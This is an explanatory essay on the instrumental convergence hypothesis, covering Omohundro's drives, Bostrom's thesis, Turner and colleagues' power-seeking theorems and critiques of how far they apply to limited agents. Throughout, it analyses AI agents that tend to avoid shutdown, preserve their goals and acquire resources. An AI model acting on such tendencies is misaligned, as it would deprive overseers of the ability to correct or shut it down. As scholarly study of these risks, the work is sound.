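# Instrumental convergence in agents with limited computation and approximate objectives

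## What instrumental convergence claims, and how real agents fall short of the ideal

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will still tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping options open. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it values because they lead to the final ones. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect stamps have different final goals, but both have a use for money. "Convergence" here means that different agents arrive at the same means, not that a learning algorithm settles on a stable solution during training.

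Most writing on instrumental convergence concerns artificial intelligence, where the hypothesis may help predict what a future system will do to reach its goals, even if nobody knows what those goals are. But the arguments usually start from an agent that knows exactly what it wants and picks the best way to get it. People fall short of this ideal, and so do the machines they build, which work towards goals that are only roughly right, consider only a few plans and make mistakes. How much of the hypothesis applies to such agents is disputed.

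### The claim and the usual list of means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the pioneering case for instrumental convergence. It argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a plan in which it stays on serves that goal better than nearly any plan in which it doesn't. Extra machines and a better program would also help it play. Its builders don't need to give it a desire to survive or to own things, because the goal of playing chess is enough to produce these drives if the robot can work out what the goal requires.

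Omohundro's list included self-improvement, clarifying one's own goals, behaving rationally, protecting those goals from change, protecting oneself and acquiring resources. Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and its standard wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named five means, most of them with conditions attached:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around. Copies of a program may do as well as the original, so the survival of one particular body or machine matters less for software.
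- Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is likelier to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them. This does not apply to subgoals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions, unless they cost more than they bring in. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own.
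- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways of turning what one has into what one wants.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time go into almost any project.

Bostrom thought the last of these applied surprisingly widely. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep spending resources on checking and rechecking the count, as long as this used up nothing it cared about. But he was just as clear that the reason doesn't always hold. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may do better not to try. He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults file a tax return, which serves many of their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

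### Helping a goal and being pursued

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many possible goals and in many circumstances. The second is that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom wrote that the first claim implies the second, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it does.

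The first claim is about which means help achieve which ends, and it can be true even in a world with no agents. The second is about behaviour. For the second to follow from the first, an agent has to notice that the means would help, be able to pursue it, judge it a better use of effort than the alternatives, and then actually pursue it. The stamp collector, for example, would benefit from money, but she may still not apply for a grant that a local foundation offers to collectors. She may not know about it, may be unable to write a decent application, may think the fortnight is better spent at auctions, or may never get round to applying.

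Bostrom wrote that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, so he concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence whose reasoning far exceeds any human's. Little further argument is needed to conclude that such an agent will pursue means that are useful to it, but the same conclusion about a weaker agent needs a separate argument. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that some means are worth pursuing for a wide range of ends, which leaves open which agents will in fact pursue them.

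### What the theorem about optimal policies proves

Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A reward that arrives t steps from now is weighted by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step, while one with γ near 1 gives substantial weight even to distant rewards. An optimal policy collects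 the largest possible total discounted reward.

The authors then needed a measure of how well placed an agent is, whatever it happens to want. They took the best total that an agent could obtain from a state s under a reward function R, written V\*(s), and averaged it over many reward functions drawn from some distribution D. With two adjustments this gives the quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

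The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there forever has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

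However, POWER depends on D. If every reward function in D puts all its reward in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER of any state. To get results that do not depend on the choice of D, Turner and colleagues compared each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all functions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit in the same sense. They say a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as support the reverse, with ties counting for neither side.

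*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has only three outcomes. The player can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and together they make up one orbit.

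| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | What an optimal agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The agent stays alive under four of the six permutations, even though it has no built-in aversion to ghosts and in two of those four it ranks death above one of the fruits. It usually survives because two of the three outcomes require staying alive, so the highest utility is assigned to one of them twice as often as to death. With a hundred fruits instead of two, and all the utilities different, death would have the highest utility in only one of every 101 permutations.

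The general proof uses the same kind of swapping. If a reward function makes the option with fewer possibilities strictly better, swapping the rewards of that option's outcomes with those of matching outcomes on the larger side reverses the preference. Different reward functions are mapped to different counterparts, so the smaller side can be strictly better for at most half of an orbit. The proof requires the matching outcomes to exist, and the theorems' conditions specify what that requires.

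One result holds at every discount factor. Suppose the futures open to the agent after action a contain a copy of those open after action b, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every future after b into a future after a. Suppose also that the agent can reach those states only by taking a or b now. Then a is optimal for most reward functions. If b also never leads back to the present state, a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions. Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have symmetries this exact.

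The main theorem of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" requires weaker assumptions but covers only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the final destination counts. If one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the other destinations worth having, then for most reward functions the optimal agent ends up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. A corollary applies this to shutdown, which modellers usually represent as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in other states instead, most reward functions make it optimal to stay out of the shutdown state. In the full game of Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of destinations within reach.

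Optimal agents do not always head for the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment with random rewards, where going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3. Northeast is still the optimal move with probability 2/3, and north with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains from going north under a few goals can outweigh small gains from going northeast under most goals. Even if agents never make a mistake, most of them may not pursue the state that is more useful on average.

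"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and it states that it does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that its main conclusions carry over to learned policies, which are rarely optimal. It also notes that counting the members of an orbit treats every rearrangement of the rewards as equally important, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Critics of the theorem's scope have since argued this point more strongly.

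### Agents that cannot find the best option

Economists recognized the gap between ideal and real agents long before AI became a common worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory has complete information about its options, foresees the consequences of each, and can work out which is best, even when that takes an enormous amount of computation. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one that has only the information and computing power available to real organisms. The statistician Leonard Savage later pointed out that, according to the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit first, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

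Simon's best-known alternative is satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level in advance and looks through its options until it finds one that meets the level. It then stops, so it may never learn that a better option was available.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that a perfectly rational agent cannot exist in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. They therefore define optimality over programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best in a given environment, out of all those its machine can run. Such an agent may still make plenty of poor moves. Most real agents presumably fall short of this standard too.

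Real agents are not ideal, but Omohundro argued that capable ones would make themselves so. In his talk he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. Markets and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that some competitor is already exploiting. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them, and would have reason to remove them as long as the repair did not take too many resources. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of tidying them up. Omohundro seems to concede most of this with his condition about resources, since an agent with little computation to spare may find that nearly every repair takes too much.

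A limit on knowledge can also change which means are worth pursuing. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another, so both are easy to find. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only a single action, and an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find either. A perfect agent has three choices on the right and two on the left, and so has more POWER on the right. The learner in effect has one choice on the right and two on the left. Turner and colleagues adapt their measure to such cases by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. With rewards again uniform between 0 and 1, the starting state's adapted POWER is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once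 it knows about the three easy final states and 5/6 when it knows all five. Keeping options open still makes sense for the learner, but only the options it can find count, so it has reason to go left when a perfect agent would have reason to go right.

Errors in an agent's objective, its model of the world, or its choice of action can all affect its behaviour. The small Pac-Man game shows how these errors differ. Suppose the designers prefer the cherry to the apple, and the apple to death.

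The objective is wrong if training leads the agent to assign the highest utility to the apple or the ghost. In the first case it picks the wrong fruit and survives, and in the second it dies. Either way, it chooses perfectly by the utilities it has, but they aren't the ones its designers intended. The model is wrong if the agent has the intended utilities but believes that the cherry is on the left. The choice is wrong if the agent has the right utilities and the right model but goes left anyway, because its selection is noisy or because it stopped searching after the first route. Seeing Pac-Man walk into the ghost would not be enough to tell which of the three errors had occurred.

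The theorem about optimal policies still applies to an agent with the wrong objective, provided that the agent optimises that objective. The theorem covers whole orbits of reward functions, and the error only moves the agent to another reward function, perhaps one in the same orbit. Mistakes in the model or in the choice matter more, because they remove the optimality that the theorem assumes.

There are three main views of how far instrumental convergence applies to agents that fall short of the ideal. The first is that it still applies, because survival and resources leave more outcomes open and many clumsy ways of choosing are still retargetable, which means that permuting the agent's objective moves its choices from one set of outcomes to another. The second is that convergence depends on competence, because an agent that cannot recognise or use a useful means has no particular tendency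 to pursue it. The third is that limits give an agent additional reasons for convergence, since an agent that is unsure what will work, or what it will turn out to want, has more reason to keep its options open. The disagreement comes down to four questions: how an error in the objective affects the pursuit of power, how capable an agent must be before convergent behaviour appears, whether an imperfect agent preserves its own goals, and how wide a range of goals the claim covers.

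## The case that convergence does not need optimal choice

The proof about optimal policies works by swapping rewards, and the same method works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as a swap changes what they do. Turner and Tadepalli's "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" sets out the conditions a way of choosing must meet for swaps to reverse its choices. Many imperfect ways of choosing meet them, even choosing at random. The paper is the main support for the view that convergence doesn't require optimal choice.

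### Retargetable ways of choosing

Turner and Tadepalli treat a way of choosing as a function p(X | θ), which gives the probability that an agent with the adjustable setting θ brings about an outcome in the set X. The setting is often a utility function, but it can be anything that one can permute. In one of their examples, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.

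Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here only death, and let B be the larger set, the cherry and the apple. A way of choosing is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ that reverses every decision in A's favour, so that whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ). For an optimal Pac-Man, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry reverses every such decision, because the cherry then has the utility that made the ghost the best outcome. No permutation works in the other direction, because an optimal Pac-Man survives under four of the six variants and dies under two, and a permutation can't turn four different variants into only two.

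Simple retargetability guarantees that at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A. To get a stronger result, Turner and Tadepalli define n-fold retargetability, which needs n permutations instead of one. For every setting θ that favours A, three things must be true:

- Each of the n permutations turns θ into a setting that favours B.
- Each of the resulting settings is one that the agent is allowed to have.
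- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

Their Theorem 3.6 concludes that, in every orbit,

(number of members with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of members with p(B | θ) < p(A | θ)).

The proof counts the members of an orbit that favour B. Suppose m members favour A. Applying one of the permutations to them gives m settings that favour B, all different because a permutation never maps two settings to the same one. Each further permutation gives m more, none of them already counted, so the n permutations together give nm different members of the orbit that favour B. In Pac-Man's case n is 2, because the ghost can be swapped with the cherry or with the apple. The two variants in which death is optimal therefore yield the four in which a fruit is optimal.

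The settings must not coincide, because any that did would be counted more than once. The paper's appendix gives an artificial rule that favours death in three of the six variants. Either swap turns each of these three into a variant that favours survival, but both swaps produce the same three variants. The rule therefore favours survival no more often than death.

The theorem also implies that B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, which is two-thirds when n is 2. "At least as likely" includes ties, and the theorem does not limit the number of ties. If every member of an orbit is a tie, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ n × 0, which is true but gives no information about what the agent tends to do.

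### Seven rules, and why they all qualify

To show which ways of choosing are retargetable, Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent with a menu of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For example, an agent that can take the cherry has a lottery that gives it the cherry with probability 1. A set of lotteries B contains a copy of a set A if swapping the labels of some outcomes turns every lottery in A into a lottery in B. B contains n copies of A if there are n such swaps and each leaves the other copies unchanged. Each swap must also leave the whole menu unchanged. In the example, the set of lotteries for the two fruits contains two copies of the set for the ghost, one for each fruit.

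When B contains n copies of A in this sense, the n-fold inequality holds for each of seven decision rules:

- Optimal choice, where a set counts as chosen if it contains an option with the highest expected utility.
- Random choice among the optimal options, which differs from optimal choice only when several options tie for the top.
- Anti-optimal choice, which picks an option with the lowest expected utility.
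- Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a temperature. The higher the temperature, the noisier the choice.
- Best-of-k choice, in which the agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them. This is a simple model of an agent that considers only a few plans.
- Satisficing, here simplified to a random choice among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
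- Quantilizing, in which the agent ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top tenth.

These rules have little in common as accounts of reasoning, but each uses only the expected utilities of the options. According to Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13, any rule whose probabilities depend only on the number of options and their expected utilities satisfies the same inequality.

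The argument relies on two facts. First, such a rule is unaffected when outcomes and their utilities are relabelled together. For example, if an option offers a 70 per cent chance of a cherry worth 10, swapping cherry and ghost makes it a 70 per cent chance of a ghost worth 10, and the rule treats it as before. Second, an agent is at least as likely to choose something from a set as from any subset of it.

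Now suppose that under the utility function u the agent is more likely to choose from A than from B, and that the swap φ turns A into a copy φA inside B. Then

p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) = p(A | φu).

Both "≥" signs hold because the copy is part of B, and both "=" signs hold because relabelling everything together changes nothing. We assumed the strict inequality in the middle. Together, these relations show that the agent is more likely to choose from B than from A once the utility function has changed from u to φu. None of these steps requires the agent to prefer more utility to less.

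It follows that some very odd agents are also likely to survive in this sense. One such agent always chooses the option whose expected utility is closest to 7. Another tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or to choose Boltzmann-rationally. It qualifies because Turner and Tadepalli prove that mixing such rules preserves the result. Their paper also confirms a conjecture from the earlier work on optimal policies. This means that if going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, then right is strictly better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as left.

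Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result for an agent that maximises a randomly drawn utility function, where every permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original. Such an agent is at least as likely to head for a set of lotteries that contains a permuted copy of another, because extra lotteries can't reduce the best expected utility on offer. But they don't always increase it, since a coin toss between the cherry and the apple is never better than the better of the two fruits. Tarsney gives a decision tree in which the agent is equally likely to take either branch, even though one would count as more powerful. To guarantee that the agent is strictly more likely to prefer the larger set, Tarsney requires the copy to lie in that set's interior, which is a stronger condition than being part of the set.

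### How noise changes Pac-Man's choices

The small Pac-Man game illustrates this generality. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man dies when the ghost has a utility of 10, 5 or 0. Each column covers two of the six variants, because the other two utilities can be assigned to the fruits in either order. Turner and Tadepalli calculated the figures for optimal and anti-optimal choice, for a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 and for a satisficer with a threshold of 3. The other rows are calculated from their definitions and are not results from their paper.

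| How Pac-Man chooses | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Variants that favour survival, death or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Anti-optimal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | .993 | .007 | .000 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 10 | .506 | .307 | .186 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 100 | .350 | .333 | .317 | 6, 0, 0 |
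| Best of 2 random draws | .556 | .333 | .111 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | .500 | .500 | 0 | 2, 0, 4 |
| Quantilizing, top half | .667 | .333 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |

At temperature 1 the Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man is almost optimal. If death has the highest utility, he dies with probability .993. At temperature 10 he is only slightly more likely to die than survive, and above about 10.4 he is more likely to survive. At temperature 100 he probably survives under all six variants, including the two in which he values death most.

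The satisficer is a weaker example than the paper suggests. With a threshold of 3, it treats 10 and 5 as equally good and picks between them at random, so only the two variants in which the ghost is worth 0 strictly favour survival, and the other four are ties. A caption in the paper gives the share strictly favouring survival as two-thirds under each of the four rules it tabulates, which is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds because no variant favours death.

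The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, because Pac-Man must end up with the outcome worth 10, the outcome worth 5 or the outcome worth 0. So his average probability of death over the whole orbit is 1/3, and his average probability of survival is 2/3, at every temperature and however well or badly he chooses.

Pac-Man's survival depends less on his goal as the temperature rises. At temperature 1, his probability of surviving is below 1 per cent if death is his best outcome and above 99 per cent if it isn't. At temperature 100, it ranges only from 65 to 68 per cent. Noise doesn't weaken the tendency in the theorem, which concerns how many variants favour survival, and more of them do at high temperatures than at low ones. But at high temperatures you can hardly infer his goal from whether he survives. He survives mostly because he is alive in most of the available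 outcomes.

### Is this still about pursuing goals?

One objection to this is that survival can be an instrumental goal only for an agent that has a final goal, and an agent that picks outcomes at random has none. If random choosers also "tend to survive", the theorem may be about how many outcomes each option can lead to, not about the pursuit of goals.

The definition of retargetability gives the objection some support. In ordinary English, an agent is retargetable if you can point it at a different goal. A random chooser isn't, because changing its utility function doesn't change what it does. It counts as retargetable only because the definition requires a permutation to reverse every decision in favour of death, and a random chooser facing one ghost and two fruits never favours death. Anti-optimal choice is less of a problem, because minimising one utility function is the same as maximising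 its negative. An agent that does this has a goal, though not the one written down for it.

Turner and Tadepalli reply by distinguishing random outcomes from random actions. Their random chooser first selects an outcome at random and then follows a policy that brings it about. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In the full game of Pac-Man, a player who presses buttons at random will probably run into a ghost early on. A player who picks one of the game's thousands of possible endings at random and then plays towards it usually has to avoid the ghosts on the way, so survival is a means to reaching that ending.

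They also describe a case in which choosing among actions leads to the opposite result, using the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game. Suppose four of the five possible first moves are fatal. An agent that chooses according to rewards attached to the moves will usually make a fatal one, because there are more of them. An agent that chooses according to rewards for where it ends up will usually make the safe move, because nearly all the places it could end up come after that move. The same theorem covers both agents, but it predicts survival only if the agent chooses among long-run outcomes.

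The reply is a good answer to the charge that the theorem is trivial, but it also shows how limited the agents' imperfection is. They may be very bad at deciding where to go, but they can get there once they have decided, whereas most real agents are unreliable at both.

A count of outcomes may be enough to judge how likely a machine is to stay switched on, even if you don't know whether it does so for the sake of its goal. But the reason matters if you try to change the machine's behaviour. Suppose you offer it an outcome that it values more than any other but that requires it to be switched off. A nearly optimal agent will accept, but a very noisy one will choose this outcome hardly more often than any other, so the offer will do little to stop it from staying on.

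The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different worry about counting in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about optimal policies implies that most reward functions favour going there over doing anything else. If defenders of the theorem accept this, telling agents about Dreamland seems to be an easy way to make them safe. If the defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and would value them alike, they give up the kind of counting used to show that agents avoid shutdown.

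Thorstad directs this criticism at the theorem about optimal policies, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to its successors, and this one does. If the designers of Pac-Man added a hundred different death scenes and each counted as a separate outcome, the set of deaths would contain fifty copies of the set of two fruits. The inequality would then favour death for all seven rules.

It seems more reasonable that Pac-Man would value the death scenes equally. In that case, he could not plausibly have a utility function that gives 10 to one scene and 0 to another, but the theorem applies only if permuting his utilities gives other goals he could have. Counting outcomes is informative only when the agent might care about the differences between them. For most goals, the many things one can do while alive probably differ in ways that matter, and scenes of one's death probably don't, but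 the theorem doesn't prove this.

### What the agent's errors and options must be like

Turner and Tadepalli give an example of a decision rule that is not retargetable. Their stubborn Pac-Man always goes left and dies, and no permutation of his utilities can change his decision. The seven rules avoid this problem because their errors do not depend on how outcomes are labelled. At a high temperature, a Boltzmann-rational agent makes many mistakes, but it is no more likely to make them in favour of an outcome called "ghost" than in favour of an equally valuable outcome called "cherry".

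The inequality does not require perfect symmetry. Suppose Pac-Man goes left out of habit four times in ten and chooses optimally otherwise. He survives with probability .6 if either fruit is his best outcome, and he always dies if death is his best outcome. Survival is therefore more likely than death in four of the six variants, but his average probability of survival across all six is only .4. So a tendency that holds "for most variants" can be true of an agent that usually dies. If he follows the habit more than half the time, death is more likely in all six variants and the tendency disappears.

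An agent's ignorance can also be symmetrical. Suppose an agent tries out the five opening moves for a fixed number of rounds, sometimes exploring at random, and then always repeats whichever move seemed best. Although it may never discover the best move, Turner and Tadepalli show that this learner is 4-fold retargetable from one of the moves to the other four, because it is not especially likely to overlook any particular one. An agent that finds some plans far more easily than others, like the learner among 10^(10^10) actions, lacks this symmetry.

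Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, an algorithm that approaches a retargetable rule without ever reaching it will show the same tendency after some finite time. One such algorithm is value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeatedly improving its estimates of how good each state is. The conjecture is plausible where the final rule clearly favours one side, since a close enough approximation will favour the same side. It is harder to support where the rule is tied, because small errors could break every tie in favour of death. The conjecture also does not specify how long the algorithm must run, which matters when computation is limited.

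The larger set of options must also contain copies of the smaller one, not just more options. Suppose going left still leads to certain death, but Pac-Man can no longer be sure of getting the fruit he wants. One route on the right gives him the cherry with probability .7 and the apple with probability .3, and another route reverses those probabilities. There are still two ways to survive and only one way to die. But swapping labels can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the right side doesn't contain a copy of the left.

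Whether most variants favour survival now depends on the utilities. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, an optimal Pac-Man still goes right in four of the six variants. If they are worth 10, 8 and 0, he goes left in four of the six. When the ghost is worth 8 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, his best route on the right has an expected utility of 7, so he goes left and dies. This matters for clumsy agents because clumsiness tends to make the results of plans uncertain, and it can affect some plans more than others. For example, collecting a particular piece of fruit among moving ghosts takes much more skill than running into a ghost.

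Finally, the permuted goals must be among the goals that the agent could have had. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the agent's designers. He argues that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices the designers will actually make, and that a theorem about permutations shows at most that they should exercise some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard for them, but that needs a separate argument.

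In his later paper, Thorstad adds an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with it. He also denies that adding blackmail and murder to the options would make him more likely to turn out a criminal, even though most permutations would then favour some crime.

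Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer this objection. They use the definitions of retargetability but count only goals compatible with the agent's training. They swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for that state repeatedly but the reward for shutdown only once, so the swap makes it avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to future rewards. As it gives them more weight, there are more such states to swap with, and a larger proportion of compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

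This is a more realistic set of goals than all the permutations of a utility function. Training can rule out many bad goals, but it cannot distinguish between two goals that differ only in situations that never came up during training. Thorstad could still answer that training an agent on a wide range of well-chosen examples will make some of the remaining goals much more likely than others, so the proportion of goals that favour avoiding shutdown may be very different from the probability that the agent avoids it.

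## The case that results about optimal agents do not carry over to limited ones

The imperfect agents in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can reliably bring about whichever outcome they choose, and their errors do not favour any particular outcome. Critics doubt that real agents are like this. A limit on computation affects which plans an agent thinks of, how well it compares them and whether it can carry them out, so a limited agent may not behave like an optimal agent with noise added.

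### Ngo's objection and Turner's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this argument in an online exchange with Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorem about optimal policies. Ngo thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, for example, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive success, and someone with that brain would probably be born knowing a vast amount about the world. Studying that policy doesn't help anyone predict or change what people actually do.

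Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and take infinite computation. He compared the optimal policies in Turner's theorem to a cheat sheet. In a finite Markov decision process, such a policy can be written as a table that lists the best action for each state, so an agent needs no skill to follow it. A skilled agent has to rely on rules and guesses that also work in situations it has never met. Ngo thought that following an optimal policy and acting skillfully look alike in very simple environments but are different phenomena, so a theorem about optimal policies isn't even roughly a theorem about skilled agents.

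Turner replied that a simplified model is a sensible first step, just as physicists may begin by treating a cow as a sphere and then add the differences from a real cow that turn out to matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications leave people understanding less than before, and that assuming infinite computation was more like giving the spherical cow infinite weight. He also pointed out that one can often predict a limited agent's behaviour without knowing what is optimal. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

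Turner's better argument was about what a capable agent can work out. He imagined that the laws of physics grant godlike powers to anyone who performs some long and convoluted series of actions. Performing the series would be optimal for the vast majority of goals, but Turner agreed that it would be bad reasoning to predict that real agents will do so, since they may never discover it. He thought shutdown was different because people can see that most goals are better served by staying on, so an agent that reasons better than people can presumably see it too. He compared this to predicting that chess champion Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him give checkmate in two moves, even without knowing how Kasparov would open the game.

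This is a reasonable argument about agents that are at least as good as people at spotting the advantage. It gives no reason to expect the same of weaker agents, and it applies only to means that are easy to recognize as useful. It also makes the theorem less important, because the prediction now depends on how obvious the advantage is rather than on what an optimal agent would do.

Ngo doubted that training would reliably produce agents that look for such advantages. A randomly initialised neural network trained on a random reward function may get stuck early in mediocre behaviour and never develop anything one could call a goal. He thought that even quite intelligent systems might lack whatever large-scale ambition requires. Turner accepted that the path training takes matters as well as the optimum. Ngo also argued that the goals a network learns may differ from the reward functions used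 to train it, but this concerns the range of goals more than the agent's limits.

Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding Ngo's main point. "Not listening to you about this point was a serious error", he wrote, adding that it had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about the goals that an agent represents internally and plans for, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

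Ngo objected to one way of arguing for instrumental convergence, not to the idea itself. He co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which cites Turner's theorem as a formal statement of the thesis and argues that even a policy with a goal as simple as fetching coffee would pursue survival as a means. Thorstad rejects the usual arguments for convergence on other grounds, but also notes that many of them assume agents that optimise for goals, and adds that this assumption may not be obvious.

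### What options are worth to an agent that cannot compare them

During the exchange, Turner suggested a way to measure how well placed a limited agent is. Let A be any algorithm that takes an environment M and a reward function R and produces a policy A(M, R), which need not be optimal. Then

average return of A at s = the average, over R drawn from D, of the total discounted reward that A(M, R) collects under R, starting from s.

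If an algorithm A always finds an optimal policy, its average return from a state s across reward functions is the average of V\*(s), from which Turner and colleagues constructed POWER. Turner proposed a similar definition of instrumental convergence for A, based on the share of reward functions that lead A to follow a given path. These are only definitions, so someone still has to work out, for each algorithm, which states have a high average return and whether the algorithm heads for them.

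A simple case shows how much depends on the agent's algorithm. Suppose an agent can go to a dead end with one outcome or to a fork where it chooses between two, and each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the better of the two outcomes at the fork has utility 2/3 and the worse has 1/3. If the agent picks the better one with probability q, the fork's expected utility is 1/3 + q/3.

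| Chance of picking the better outcome | Average utility at the fork | Average utility at the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .667 | .5 |
| .75 | .583 | .5 |
| .5 | .5 | .5 |

An agent that can't tell the outcomes apart gains nothing from having both. If its judgement is worse than chance, perhaps because it relies on a misleading sign of quality, it is better off at the dead end. Gaining options also usually involves some loss. If reaching the fork loses the agent .1, a perfect judge should still go there, since it would average .567 instead of the dead end's .5. The agent that is right three times in four should not, because it would average .483.

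Limits on comparison matter even more when there are many options. With 100 outcomes to choose from, a perfect judge gets .990 on average, compared with .667 for two. But an agent that has time to examine only two of the hundred, and takes the better one, still gets .667. The other 98 add nothing for this agent, so POWER would greatly overstate how much it gains from keeping them available.

These figures don't contradict the theorem about retargetable agents, which is about what agents choose, not how much they benefit. A Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. But over the six variants of his utility function, he averages 5 whether he survives or dies, so he has no instrumental reason to survive even though he tends to. If he could always take the better fruit, he would average 8.33 by surviving. For the random Pac-Man, if surviving reduced his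 utility at all, he would do better on average by dying.

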